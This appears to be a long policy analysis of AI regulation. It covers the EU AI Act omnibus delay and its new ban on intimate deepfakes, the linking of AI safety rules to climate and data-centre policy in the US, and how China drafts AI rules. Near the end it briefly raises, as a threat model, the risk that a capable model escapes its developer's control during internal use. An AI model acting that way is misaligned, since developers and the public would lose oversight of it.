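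The listing is paperwork for the company, but it may be the regulator's only clue that somebody has declared a risky system harmless. The final law keeps the listing but removes the company's summary of why the system isn't high-risk and the countries where it is on sale. Regulators can still find the company and request its full reasoning, but journalists and job applicants can't, so they lose more.

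The loss of protection is bigger for AI in machinery, at least for now. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift with an AI emergency brake that fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind some boxes. Nobody can find out why, because the system kept no record. The AI Act would have required one. Whether a record is required now depends on what the Commission adds to the machinery law. Manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

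The European Union's regulation limits the Commission's freedom by requiring the new requirements to reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. If the Commission does all this on time, the forklift will still keep records. However, the list leaves out the Act's duties on deployers, which in a warehouse fall on the employer.

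The narrower definition of a safety component probably matters less. Software that only makes a forklift more economical or comfortable to drive no longer counts. Any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, which clearly includes AI-supported braking. Ståhl and Romani worry mainly that narrowing the definition further could exclude it.

The omnibus strengthens enforcement of the Act. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, demand access to AI systems and charge companies up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they refuse to cooperate. The Commission estimated that its plans for the office would require 53 full-time staff and that it could transfer only 15 of them from other work. The final law promises "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process, so the new powers could still go largely unused.

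### How a new ban entered a deregulation bill

The Commission's proposal did not mention intimate images. After Grok's sexualised deepfakes caused a scandal, members of Parliament wanted the AI Act to ban systems that make such images. Because the omnibus had already opened the Act to amendment, Parliament and the Council could add to its list of prohibited practices without waiting for the Commission to propose a new bill.

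In the European Parliament's press release on the deal, Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped lead the negotiations, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate". The lawyers who drafted the final text also had to explain why a new prohibition belonged in a law about simplification. They said the ban would clarify companies' obligations and so help with "implementation challenges". That reads like an afterthought next to the main reason, that this material is a form of sexual violence and abuse.

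The ban covers realistic images, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Cartoons, medical images made with consent and virtual fitting rooms that expose nothing remain legal. Editing an existing intimate picture also remains legal if the edit reveals nothing more, such as a change of background.

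The hardest question was how to treat general image generators, which can make almost anything. The law requires safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk of banned images, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. The safeguards don't have to make banned images impossible to produce. A provider isn't responsible if users can get them only by significantly modifying the system. This protects developers of open models from liability for every altered copy, but the authorities will have to pursue the people who alter them, who may be anonymous.

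### A price for the delay, or a passenger?

One reading of the deal is that the ban was included to win support for the delay. Members of Parliament uneasy about postponing protections could tell voters they had also banned something terrible. The EU institutions presented the two together, and the headline of the European Commission's press release pairs simpler rules with the ban.

The course of the negotiations counts against this reading. Table.Media reports a dispute over the details of the ban, which suggests that the Council had accepted the principle by April. The two sides had also already agreed on the delay. If the ban and the delay were being traded for each other, that trade was more or less complete, yet the talks still failed over AI in products.

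The votes support the same conclusion, though less clearly. If the final text had not included the ban, roughly 180 of the 423 members who voted for it in June would have had to change sides to defeat it, assuming the others voted or abstained as they did. Even if every abstainer had also opposed it, nearly 100 supporters would still have had to switch. Some members surely cared that much about the ban, but it seems unlikely that so many would have rejected a delay they otherwise wanted.

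The ban would very probably have passed on its own. Like the Take It Down Act in the United States, it costs most companies little and has few open opponents. The AI Act also requires regular reviews of its list of prohibitions, and the Commission could have proposed the change during one of them.

The package sped up the ban. The omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to law, and the ban applied four months after that. A separate proposal would have started later and had no August deadline to meet, so the ban might well have arrived a year or more after it did. Bundling therefore had a real benefit for the people whose images would have been abused with these apps in that year. But the ban doesn't count as compensation that safety advocates extracted for the delay, because they would eventually have had it anyway.

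### Were late standards the real reason?

The EU's official explanation for the delay is that standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready, so companies would have faced high costs for uncertain benefits. The pattern of delays mostly supports this. Legislators postponed the duties that depended on the missing standards, but not those on general-purpose models, for which a code of practice already existed. Apart from the short grace period for content marking, the Act's transparency duties also began on 2 August 2026, the day regulators gained their enforcement powers (Simmons & Simmons, *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act*).

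However, a legislature that only wanted to protect local industry would also have delayed the high-risk duties and kept the strictest duties on general-purpose models on schedule. The high-risk duties fall on a great many European companies, while the strictest model duties fell at first on American ones.

The final dates are harder to reconcile with the official explanation. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to companies' readiness. If it had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that companies had what they needed, the duties in sensitive areas would have begun on 1 July. Parliament and the Council removed that link and kept the latest possible date, so the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready early.

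There was a good argument for a fixed date, which is easier to plan for and gives companies that help write the standards no reason to work slowly. But the official reason now explains only why the duties didn't start in August 2026, not why they must wait until December 2027 whatever happens in between, or why machinery is exempt. Member states were also required to set up their authorities by August 2025, so they were partly citing their own lateness as a reason to relieve companies.

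Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, makes the opposite objection. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus left this problem unsolved. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gained time. If she is right, companies will have the same complaints in 2027, with or without standards, and ask for the same relief.

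### What a delay can remove for good

The postponed high-risk duties remain in the law, unlike the liability proposal, which the Commission withdrew. But the delay can reduce protection even after the duties take effect, because systems already on sale by then stay exempt until their makers redesign them. The 2024 law also had this exemption, and moving the start date by 16 months extends it to everything that companies launch in those months.

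Suppose a company launches a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027. It can keep selling the program to private employers for years without the data checks, logs or human oversight required of a rival program launched a month later. Only older systems intended for public authorities have a deadline to comply, which is 2 August 2030.

The exemption may not last long for most software, because companies keep redesigning their programs. But the law gives them a reason not to, since a significant improvement would trigger all the duties at once. A company might leave a biased ranking program as it is because fixing it properly would end its exemption.

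The delay in standards can't justify this part of the loss of protection. Once standards exist, older systems can follow them as well as new ones, perhaps after a year or two to adapt. Legislators could have set a final date for private users to comply, as they did for public authorities. That would have kept the relief for companies that lacked standards to follow and made the loss of protection temporary. As the text stands, the omnibus cut a fair amount of paperwork, but also some protection that its official purpose didn't require it to cut.

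### Evidence to watch for in 2027

A second postponement would be the clearest sign of a lasting loss of protection, and people may see one coming before December 2027. The omnibus took 250 days to go from proposal to law, so at that pace the Commission would have to propose another delay by the end of March 2027 for it to take effect in time.

The meaning of a proposal for another delay would depend on whether the standards are ready. If they are finished and legislators still postpone the duties, the official reason for the first delay will look like a pretext. If the standards are late again, the reason will remain believable, but people who were supposed to have protection in 2026 will lose just as much. It would also suggest that the EU was wrong to let its safety duties depend so heavily on standards that nobody could force the standards bodies to finish. If the standards arrive by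 the middle of 2027 and the duties start on time, the critics will have been wrong about the delay but still right about the exempted systems.

The Commission's decisions on products will also help show whether the omnibus cut paperwork or protection. By August 2027 it must specify which of the AI Act's duties it will limit because another law already covers them. A short list of true duplicates would support the claim that the omnibus removed only unnecessary burdens. The critics would have a stronger case if the list is long, or if it equates a general duty to make safe products with a specific duty to keep logs. For machinery, outsiders can check the new requirements one by one against the articles that the omnibus requires the Commission to reflect.

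Sales records could show how much protection the exemption removes. If companies launch unusually many high-risk systems in the autumn of 2027 and then avoid redesigning them, the 16-month delay will have removed far more than 16 months of protection. Regulators may find this hard to measure, because the duty to register high-risk systems starts at the same time as the other duties, and systems launched earlier may never appear in the database.

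## Do climate and energy goals help or hinder AI safety rules?

The European Union once bundled climate policy with trade to save a rule rather than loosen one. In 2004 the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty limiting industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, was close to failing. It could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it, and those that had ratified accounted for about 44%. The United States, with 36%, had pulled out, so the treaty depended on Russia, with 17%. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the EU's support. That May the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help Kyoto's chances. Russia ratified the treaty in the autumn, and it took effect in February 2005.

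Russia gave up little by accepting its Kyoto target, which was to keep emissions at their 1990 level. Its emissions had fallen by about a third since then as Soviet industry collapsed, so it had nothing to cut and could sell unused allowances. The link also didn't last, since Russia joined the WTO in 2012 and took on no Kyoto target for the years after that. Linkage probably helped to get Russia's signature, but the case is little evidence of whether it can make a government accept an expensive duty.

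Some AI safety advocates hope that climate and energy policy can help them as trade helped the Kyoto Protocol. Environmental groups have members and lawyers, and people who live near a planned data centre go to planning meetings. Governments also have long-standing powers over building permits, while few have any power to stop the release of an AI model. However, linking safety rules to climate policy could also bring in opponents who would accept an audit rule but not a limit on building data centres. It also makes a safety rule more vulnerable to a change of government, because the next one may hold different views on climate change.

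### Why possible allies may refuse a link

Countries sometimes choose not to link two negotiations even when linking them would bring more countries into a treaty. In *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori model countries that first vote on whether to link two negotiations. One is about cutting emissions, which benefits every country whether or not it signs. The other is about shared research, which mainly benefits the countries that take part. Alone, the climate treaty attracts few members, because most countries would rather benefit from others' cuts without making their own. If the two are linked, a country that wants the research must also cut emissions. The joint treaty has more members than the climate treaty would have alone, but never more than the research deal would have alone.

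Suppose that three of ten countries would sign the climate treaty, all ten would sign the research deal, and six would sign a treaty combining the two. A country that signs only the research deal gets 4 units of benefit from other countries' emission cuts and 9 from research, for a total of 13. Under the joint treaty, it would get 7 from the larger cuts, after subtracting the cost of its own, but only 5 from research because four partners would have left. Its total would fall to 12, so it votes against combining the treaties, even though doing so would double the number of countries cutting emissions.

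One such vote blocks the link because the model requires unanimity. The model also assumes very cautious countries, which compare their worst result with the link to their best result without it. Majority voting would make linkage easier, as Carraro and Marchiori note, and the extra effort of negotiating two subjects at once would make it harder. Legislatures decide by majority, but advocacy groups are more like the countries in the model, since each can refuse to join a campaign that might drive away its supporters.

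Environmental groups also respond differently to the same offer. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* follows 32 of them from 2002 to 2023. The Sierra Club lobbied Congress on about 96 bills a year but was reluctant to endorse US trade deals with environmental clauses. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which had the international ties that help a group enforce such clauses, was more supportive. If AI bills work the same way, a promise of clean power may not win over environmental groups unless they also get a way to check it, such as public figures on each data centre's electricity use.

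### Energy duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applied energy rules and safety rules to the same companies, which allows a comparison of how the two fared. Parliament's June 2023 draft would have required developers of foundation models to follow standards for reducing energy use and to build in ways to measure their models' consumption, but the final law requires much less.

| Matter | Parliament, June 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | Result |
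|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Measure and log energy use; follow standards to reduce energy use and waste | Record known or estimated energy use in documents that the AI Office can request | Text: a duty to record, with no duty to reduce |
| High-risk systems | Design them to log energy use and environmental impact | No logging duty; the Commission must ask for standards on resource use | Text: binding duty dropped |
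| Wider environmental effects | A general principle for all AI systems; part of deployers' impact assessments | Voluntary codes of conduct | Text: voluntary |
| Stronger rules later | None planned | The Commission reports on energy-efficiency standards by August 2028 and considers binding measures | Postponed |

Even the duty to record has gaps. The public has no right to see the figures, and developers of open-source models below the stricter tier don't have to produce the documents.

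The negotiators kept the requirement to test the most capable models for dangerous behaviour but dropped the requirement to log electricity use, even though logging costs a developer far less. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite, that cheaper rules are more likely to survive. A likely reason is that Parliament's negotiators cared more about the tests. They spent weeks defending binding duties on foundation models against France, Germany and Italy, while the energy rules received little attention.

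Parliament may have given up some energy rules in return for safety rules, in which case the energy rules helped as a bargaining chip, but nobody has published evidence of such a trade. The energy rules also weren't needed to win votes. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, so it would have passed easily even if all of the roughly 70 Green members had voted against it. The energy rules probably had little effect on the safety rules.

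The energy figure could still help safety regulators in a small way, by letting them check whether a developer has passed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and draws one kilowatt, including cooling, a training run at the threshold would use about 7 gigawatt-hours. If a developer reported that much electricity but only a tenth of the operations, the regulator would have reason to question the report. The link between energy and safety goals is therefore at least partly substantive, since the same record is useful for both.

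### The order on federal sites

Six days before he left office in January 2025, President Joe Biden tied AI safety to clean power in an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites on federal land where companies could build data centres for frontier AI.

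Companies that built data centres on federal land had to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, according to PolicyRisk's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). A company running its chips at night therefore couldn't count solar power generated at noon towards that use. Companies also had to protect their models from theft and help evaluate the national security risks of models they developed on the sites. They could avoid these duties by building on private land.

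Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025, in section 4 of *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The order had set a target for construction to start by January 2026, so its conditions ended before companies were due to start building.

The different parts of the order had different fates:

- Federal land: Trump kept the idea of building data centres on it, and offered loans, grants and tax incentives to projects such as data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand.
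- Clean power: the new order dropped the requirement and told agencies to speed up environmental reviews.
- Model evaluations: they ended as a condition of using federal land, but returned in 2026 as the voluntary reviews led by the National Security Agency (NSA).
- Protection against theft: Trump's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for new security standards for data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies.

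The safety condition seems to have been repealed because of the policies bundled with it. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House justified the repeal by objecting to "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). It did not object to model evaluations, which the administration itself later requested.

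A separate order might not have lasted longer, though. Trump revoked Biden's main AI safety order, which had no clean-power condition, on his first day in office. The infrastructure order lasted six months longer, probably because he also wanted data centres. Tying evaluations to construction may have kept them in force longer, while the clean-power condition gave Trump a reason to replace the whole order. An evaluation requirement tied only to the use of federal land would have had a better chance of surviving.

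### The Paris summit

A month after Biden's order, governments met in Paris for the third in a series of international AI summits. The first two, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, had focused mainly on safety. The Paris declaration was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

| Meeting | Who signed | Safety commitments | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
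| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China | Recognise that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; work together to identify risks and develop policies | AI's possible benefits for climate and clean energy |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies | Companies publish safety frameworks and don't develop or release models whose severe risks they can't keep below set limits; ministers work on shared risk thresholds | Ministers ask developers to consider energy and resource use |
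| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India | Note the earlier voluntary commitments; continue work on transparency and false information | Sustainable AI is a main priority; study AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency |

The Paris AI summit added the least on safety. At the Seoul summit, companies had made a specific promise, due by the Paris meeting, but the Paris declaration only noted that promise and contained no further requests. The summit also covered jobs, culture, public-interest AI and the environment, which left less room for safety.

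Climate policy doesn't explain why Britain didn't sign the summit statement. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't say enough about national security. At the same summit, Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainable AI. Britain and the United States had also both supported the Seoul ministers' statement, which mentioned energy use.

The American refusal is harder to interpret because the government had changed since Seoul. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris mostly attacked heavy regulation of AI, though he also criticised allies for driving reliable power off their grids. The Trump administration would probably have disliked a strong safety declaration even without climate language. France used the summit to attract investment in data centres, so competition for industry may have weakened the safety text more than climate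 goals did.

### Senator Warner's two bills

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried pairing the subjects more loosely. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from his office, presents a bill on data centres and a bill on testing frontier models as parts of one plan. The bills are separate, so Congress could pass either without the other.

The testing bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. Developers that don't comply could face penalties of at least $100,000 a day. The bill is stronger than Trump's voluntary review, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers wouldn't need approval to release a model or have to fix the problems the NSA found. They also wouldn't have to wait for the NSA to finish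 testing.

The data-centre bill covers sites that draw 25 megawatts or more. Their operators would have to report electricity and water use, and the government would publish the figures. Unless its building earned a high rating for environmental design, an AI data centre would also lose a tax break that lets companies deduct much of the cost of equipment in its first year.

Warner could have made the tax break depend on model testing too. The threat of losing it might have persuaded some developers to comply, as enforcement linkage predicts. But data centre owners often don't train the models themselves. An owner could lose its tax break because a tenant skipped a test, unless the law let the owner require proof of testing in the lease.

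The two bills currently share little beyond a justification, so a supporter of cheaper electricity has no reason to support NSA testing. Keeping them separate also protects each bill from the other's opponents. The data-centre figures could help safety officials find very large computing sites, which would restore part of the reporting that ended when Biden's 2023 order was revoked. King & Spalding's lawyers expect neither bill to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in January 2027.

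### A pause on building until safety laws exist

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a much tighter link. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws that did all of the following:

- required the government to approve AI products before release
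- prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the companies' wealth with the public
- ensured that new data centres didn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and created union jobs
- let affected communities reject a data centre

One of those laws would also have to end the pause explicitly. In the meantime, the United States would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

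The pause would change what happens if Congress fails to pass a safety law. Today, companies would go on building, so legislators who want growth can wait. Under the bill, companies could build no new data centres, so those legislators would need a deal too. Few other proposals would give safety advocates as much bargaining power.

A later Congress could repeal the pause without passing any of the laws it requires. The industry and the states that want data centres would start pressing for repeal at once. The long list of conditions makes such a repeal more likely, because even legislators who accepted pre-release approval might refuse to ban subsidies or share companies' wealth. Existing data centres could keep running, so the pause would limit future computing power more than it would control models that companies can already train.

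### Did the pairing widen support?

Linking AI safety to climate and energy goals has brought safety advocates at least one kind of ally, environmental groups. When Food & Water Watch first called for a national pause on data centers in October 2025, most people dismissed the idea, its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Within months, other groups had joined and Sen. Bernie Sanders was promoting it. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had enacted local pauses, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

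The idea has gained attention in Congress but no votes. The House version has been in committee since June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). On 17 November several current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the floor. But Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) quotes Chellie Pingree of Maine objecting to data centres because of energy prices, the grid, pollution and health. Government testing of AI models before release would solve none of those problems, so she and others who share her objections might settle for a law on electricity bills.

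Republican interest raises the same doubt. Senator Josh Hawley called for a national pause on data centre construction after his party's losses in November, and Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists several senators who might work with him. Hawley also cares about safety and investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, but these senators mostly want data centres to pay their own costs. Matt Hasan, an economist, told the magazine that a coalition demanding accountability is not necessarily prepared to halt construction.

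Congress has also moved faster on data-centre costs than on AI safety. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that in September 2026 the House was preparing to vote on protecting residents from those costs while no vote on AI regulation was in sight. Opponents later blocked a Senate bill on costs, even though Trump had said he would sign it. The costs issue evidently had its own support and obstacles, and didn't need safety rules to reach the floor.

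Polls give very different answers about a pause, depending on what else people can choose:

| Poll, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| National, reported in June | 49% support a pause on new data centres, 16% oppose it, and the rest take no side or don't know |
| National, July | 57% prefer clear rules on transparency, community input and bills; 23% prefer a pause |
| Oregon, reported in August | 89% want safety tests and state monitoring of the most powerful models; 66% support a temporary pause |

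The June figures come from Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In the July poll, published in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 2,202 registered voters were asked to choose between a pause and rules, which probably explains much of the gap. The group campaigns for AI regulation and has its own proposal for data-centre rules, so it had a reason to offer that choice. Becker and Sagatelova's *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* also found limited support for a national pause in a March survey of 1,000 registered voters.

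The Oregon poll is the most useful because it asked about both subjects. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reports that 77% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans supported the pause. Support for the pause was broad, but 23 points lower than for safety tests. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, a joint coalition is never larger than the more popular of the two separate ones. If the same holds for voters, tying safety tests to a pause could lose them supporters. The pause might still bring in people who care enough to lobby, which an opinion poll doesn't measure.

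State votes don't show whether climate and energy goals help or hinder AI safety rules, because state bills have mostly left AI safety out. Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centres larger than 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The House then voted 72 to 65 to override her, 20 votes short of the required two-thirds (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, lists bills in other states with conditions about grid connections, costs and planning. Like Sanders's bill, a Wisconsin bill would block data centres until the legislature enacts certain rules, but those rules cover matters such as statewide planning.

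New York went furthest. In June 2026 its legislature passed a one-year data centre moratorium with rules on household costs, renewable energy and labour standards (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order that stops large new data centres by suspending their environmental permits, according to Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*. She could do this at once because the permit system already existed.

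Safety advocates could find that power very useful, but a legislature would first have to make model testing a condition of a permit. An agency that issues water or air permits generally has to judge a project's effects on water or air, and a court would probably overturn a refusal based on what an AI model might do. Even with such a law, a developer could train the model in another state. New York had already passed its frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, so Hochul didn't need to tie safety rules to permits.

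In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a more direct safety bill, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). If it gains different sponsors from Sanders' earlier data-centre bill, that will help show which supporters each cause attracts. A survey could test this more directly by asking half its respondents about a pause that ends when the grid is ready, and the other half about one that also requires AI safety laws.

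## Does bundling work differently in China?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has much the same power over chatbots as New York has over data centres, because companies must file most chatbots with it before offering them to the public. It created that requirement without a legislative vote. Bargaining theory assumes that each side can refuse a deal. It may still apply in China, even though one party controls every institution, because officials who can't vote a rule down can delay it, decline to sign it or enforce it half-heartedly, and in 2023 the CAC gave up much of what it had proposed.

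### Who can block or delay a rule

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) usually makes rules. The CAC gets a problem onto the party leadership's agenda, writes a draft with help from scholars, some of them attached to other ministries, and then brings in other agencies to sign the final version. Agencies that sign are more willing to cooperate and help with enforcement. An agency that dislikes a draft therefore has some leverage, because the CAC wants its signature.

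| Body | Main interest | How it can change or delay a rule |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Control of online content | Writes drafts; registers AI services |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry | Economic growth | Signs rules; has pushed for checks on their economic effects |
| Industry and science ministries | Manufacturing and research | Sign rules; experts attached to them help write drafts |
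| State Council and legislature | The government's yearly programme | Decide whether an AI law moves forward |
| Provinces | Investment and local companies | Decide how eagerly to carry out national policy |
| Companies | Workable rules | Lobby, usually in private; hold back products |

Xi Jinping, the party leader, can overrule everyone else involved, but Sheehan found no sign that he had managed AI rules in detail. That left others room to argue about the rules. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, got "deepfakes" replaced with the milder "deep synthesis", which became the official term in a 2022 regulation.

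The ministries also compete with each other. The order of signatures on a major rule affects budgets and careers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The NDRC has gained influence since late 2022, partly by promoting reviews of whether new regulations would hurt the economy or business confidence. These reviews give it a reason to be consulted before a rule is final, though not a veto.

### What "development and security" means in practice

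Chinese officials justify nearly every AI measure as serving both development and security. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that the justice minister, He Rong, described plans for an AI law in these terms in March 2026. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it can refer to an unreliable chatbot, a hacked server or forbidden political speech.

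The formula doesn't specify how much growth to give up for how much safety. It mostly limits the arguments officials can make. The CAC has to explain why its controls won't hold back the industry, and the NDRC has to explain why looser rules are still secure. Supporters of growth have responded by arguing that falling behind is itself a security risk. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, titled an analysis of the 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in party circles. On that reasoning, a ministry can ask for a weaker safety rule in the name of security.

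Rules meant for political control can also bring other protections into law. The CAC's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms began with the party's fear that news apps, rather than officials, were deciding what people read. While officials were drafting it, journalists and academics exposed the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery workers. The final regulation protects those workers, limits unfair pricing and lets users turn recommendations off. Protecting workers had little to do with the party's original concern, but it was added to a rule the leadership already wanted. This resembles a member of Congress attaching a rider to a defence bill, except that the protections were attached to information control instead of defence.

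### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The final text, the Interim Measures, followed on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft, from DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final version, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article numbers are in brackets.

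| Matter | April draft | July text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" (4) | The same, and users must comply too (4) | Survives, with wider scope |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (4) | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (4) | Text: a duty to try |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (7) | Providers take effective measures to improve it (7) | Text: a duty to try |
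| Discrimination | Prevent it in design, data and services (4); no discriminatory output based on a user's race or sex (12) | Prevent it in design, data and services (4) | Mostly survives |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services offered to the public (6) | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people (17) | Scope: narrower on paper |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months by retraining or similar means (15) | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities (14) | Deadline dropped, report added |
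| Profiling users from what they type | Banned (11) | No ban | Dropped |
| Research and internal use | Covered, on DigiChina's reading (2) | Exempt if the public can't use the service (2) | Scope: narrower |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension or termination, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (20) | Warnings and suspension (21) | Enforcement: weaker |
| Support for the industry | One article (3) | Three articles (3, 5, 6) | Expanded |
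| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other bodies | Shared responsibility |

The new development articles promise "equal emphasis on development and security", shared computing resources and more public training data, but they don't require companies to do anything. The draft cited only laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information as its legal basis, and the final text adds the law on scientific and technological progress. But the first article of the final text also adds national security and the public interest to the aims of the rules, according to a second translation, Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

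The controls that mattered most to the party survived. Zou and Zhang describe the safety and security of content as a particular concern of the measures, and the CAC gave up least here. The wording of the assessment duty became narrower, but a popular chatbot can obviously influence public opinion, so its developer would be unwise to assume it was exempt. By 4 September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly completed filings and received approval to offer their services. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, and describes special CAC teams that check how models answer politically sensitive questions. These controls have therefore been put into practice, which is true of few of the American or European rules.

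The exemption for research and internal use is the most important loss for anyone worried about very capable models. A company could use a model internally to write software or design experiments without any security assessment under the Interim Measures. That makes sense if the aim is to control what the public reads, but much less if the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, which could happen before the public sees it.

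The loss of the fines is fairly minor. The largest was about $14,000, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu, and regulators can still impose larger fines under other laws. The CAC kept suspension as a penalty, which is a much more serious threat to a company that has just launched a chatbot.

### Why the CAC gave way

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from legal experts, research institutes and companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. But the consultation closed on 10 May and the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, so officials probably began rewriting before all the comments had arrived.

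According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. The 2023 rules came when they felt weak, because ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, American limits on chip sales threatened to keep them there, and economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022. The people who wanted growth therefore had more influence than they would have had two years earlier.

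Technical limits are a simpler explanation for part of the change. Before the final version came out, Sheehan pointed out that nobody could guarantee the truth of training data taken from millions of websites, or stop a language model from making things up. A regulator who wanted any Chinese chatbots at all had to soften the accuracy duties, regardless of lobbying. But technical limits can't explain why the CAC dropped the ban on profiling users. Companies could have complied with that ban, and it protected people's privacy, so its removal is better evidence that business interests weakened a workable safeguard.

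The six extra signatures are weaker evidence of a bargain than they look, because the CAC normally adds other agencies at the end. Four bodies signed the algorithm regulation and three signed the one on deep synthesis. The NDRC had signed neither, but this time it came second on the list. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) also lists the education, science and industry ministries among the signatories. Sun and Zeng think the CAC became less prominent as a result, with other ministries taking on the job of promoting AI.

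How much any of the ministries demanded in return for signing is unknown, because there is no public record of their objections or of which comments the CAC accepted. A private instruction from the leadership would have left the same evidence in the text.

Even so, the result fits one part of the theory fairly well. If the CAC had insisted on its draft, there would have been few legal chatbots without a deal, and the gap with the United States would have widened, which the party did not want either. Baidu had leverage without a veto because the government needed someone to build a chatbot, and Baidu had one that it could not fully release under those rules. The party had much less reason to compromise on political content, because no rival ministry could gain from opposing the party on it.

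### The comprehensive law that keeps moving back

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing a draft AI law for the legislature. Scholars expected it to build on the separate rules for algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. Some of them, including Zhang and Yang, wrote their own version, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It says when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI, and it lets developers train on copyrighted works in most cases. Pairing a duty that companies fear with a freedom they want is the kind of trade that bargaining theory predicts.

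The official AI law made little progress. In the State Council's plan for 2025, it "did not advance on the priority ladder", according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025). The 2026 plan lists 14 bills to send to the legislature, each with a named drafting agency, and 28 more that agencies are preparing, but none of the 42 is an AI law. China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* shows that AI appears instead in the introduction, which promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" but names no specific law or drafting agency.

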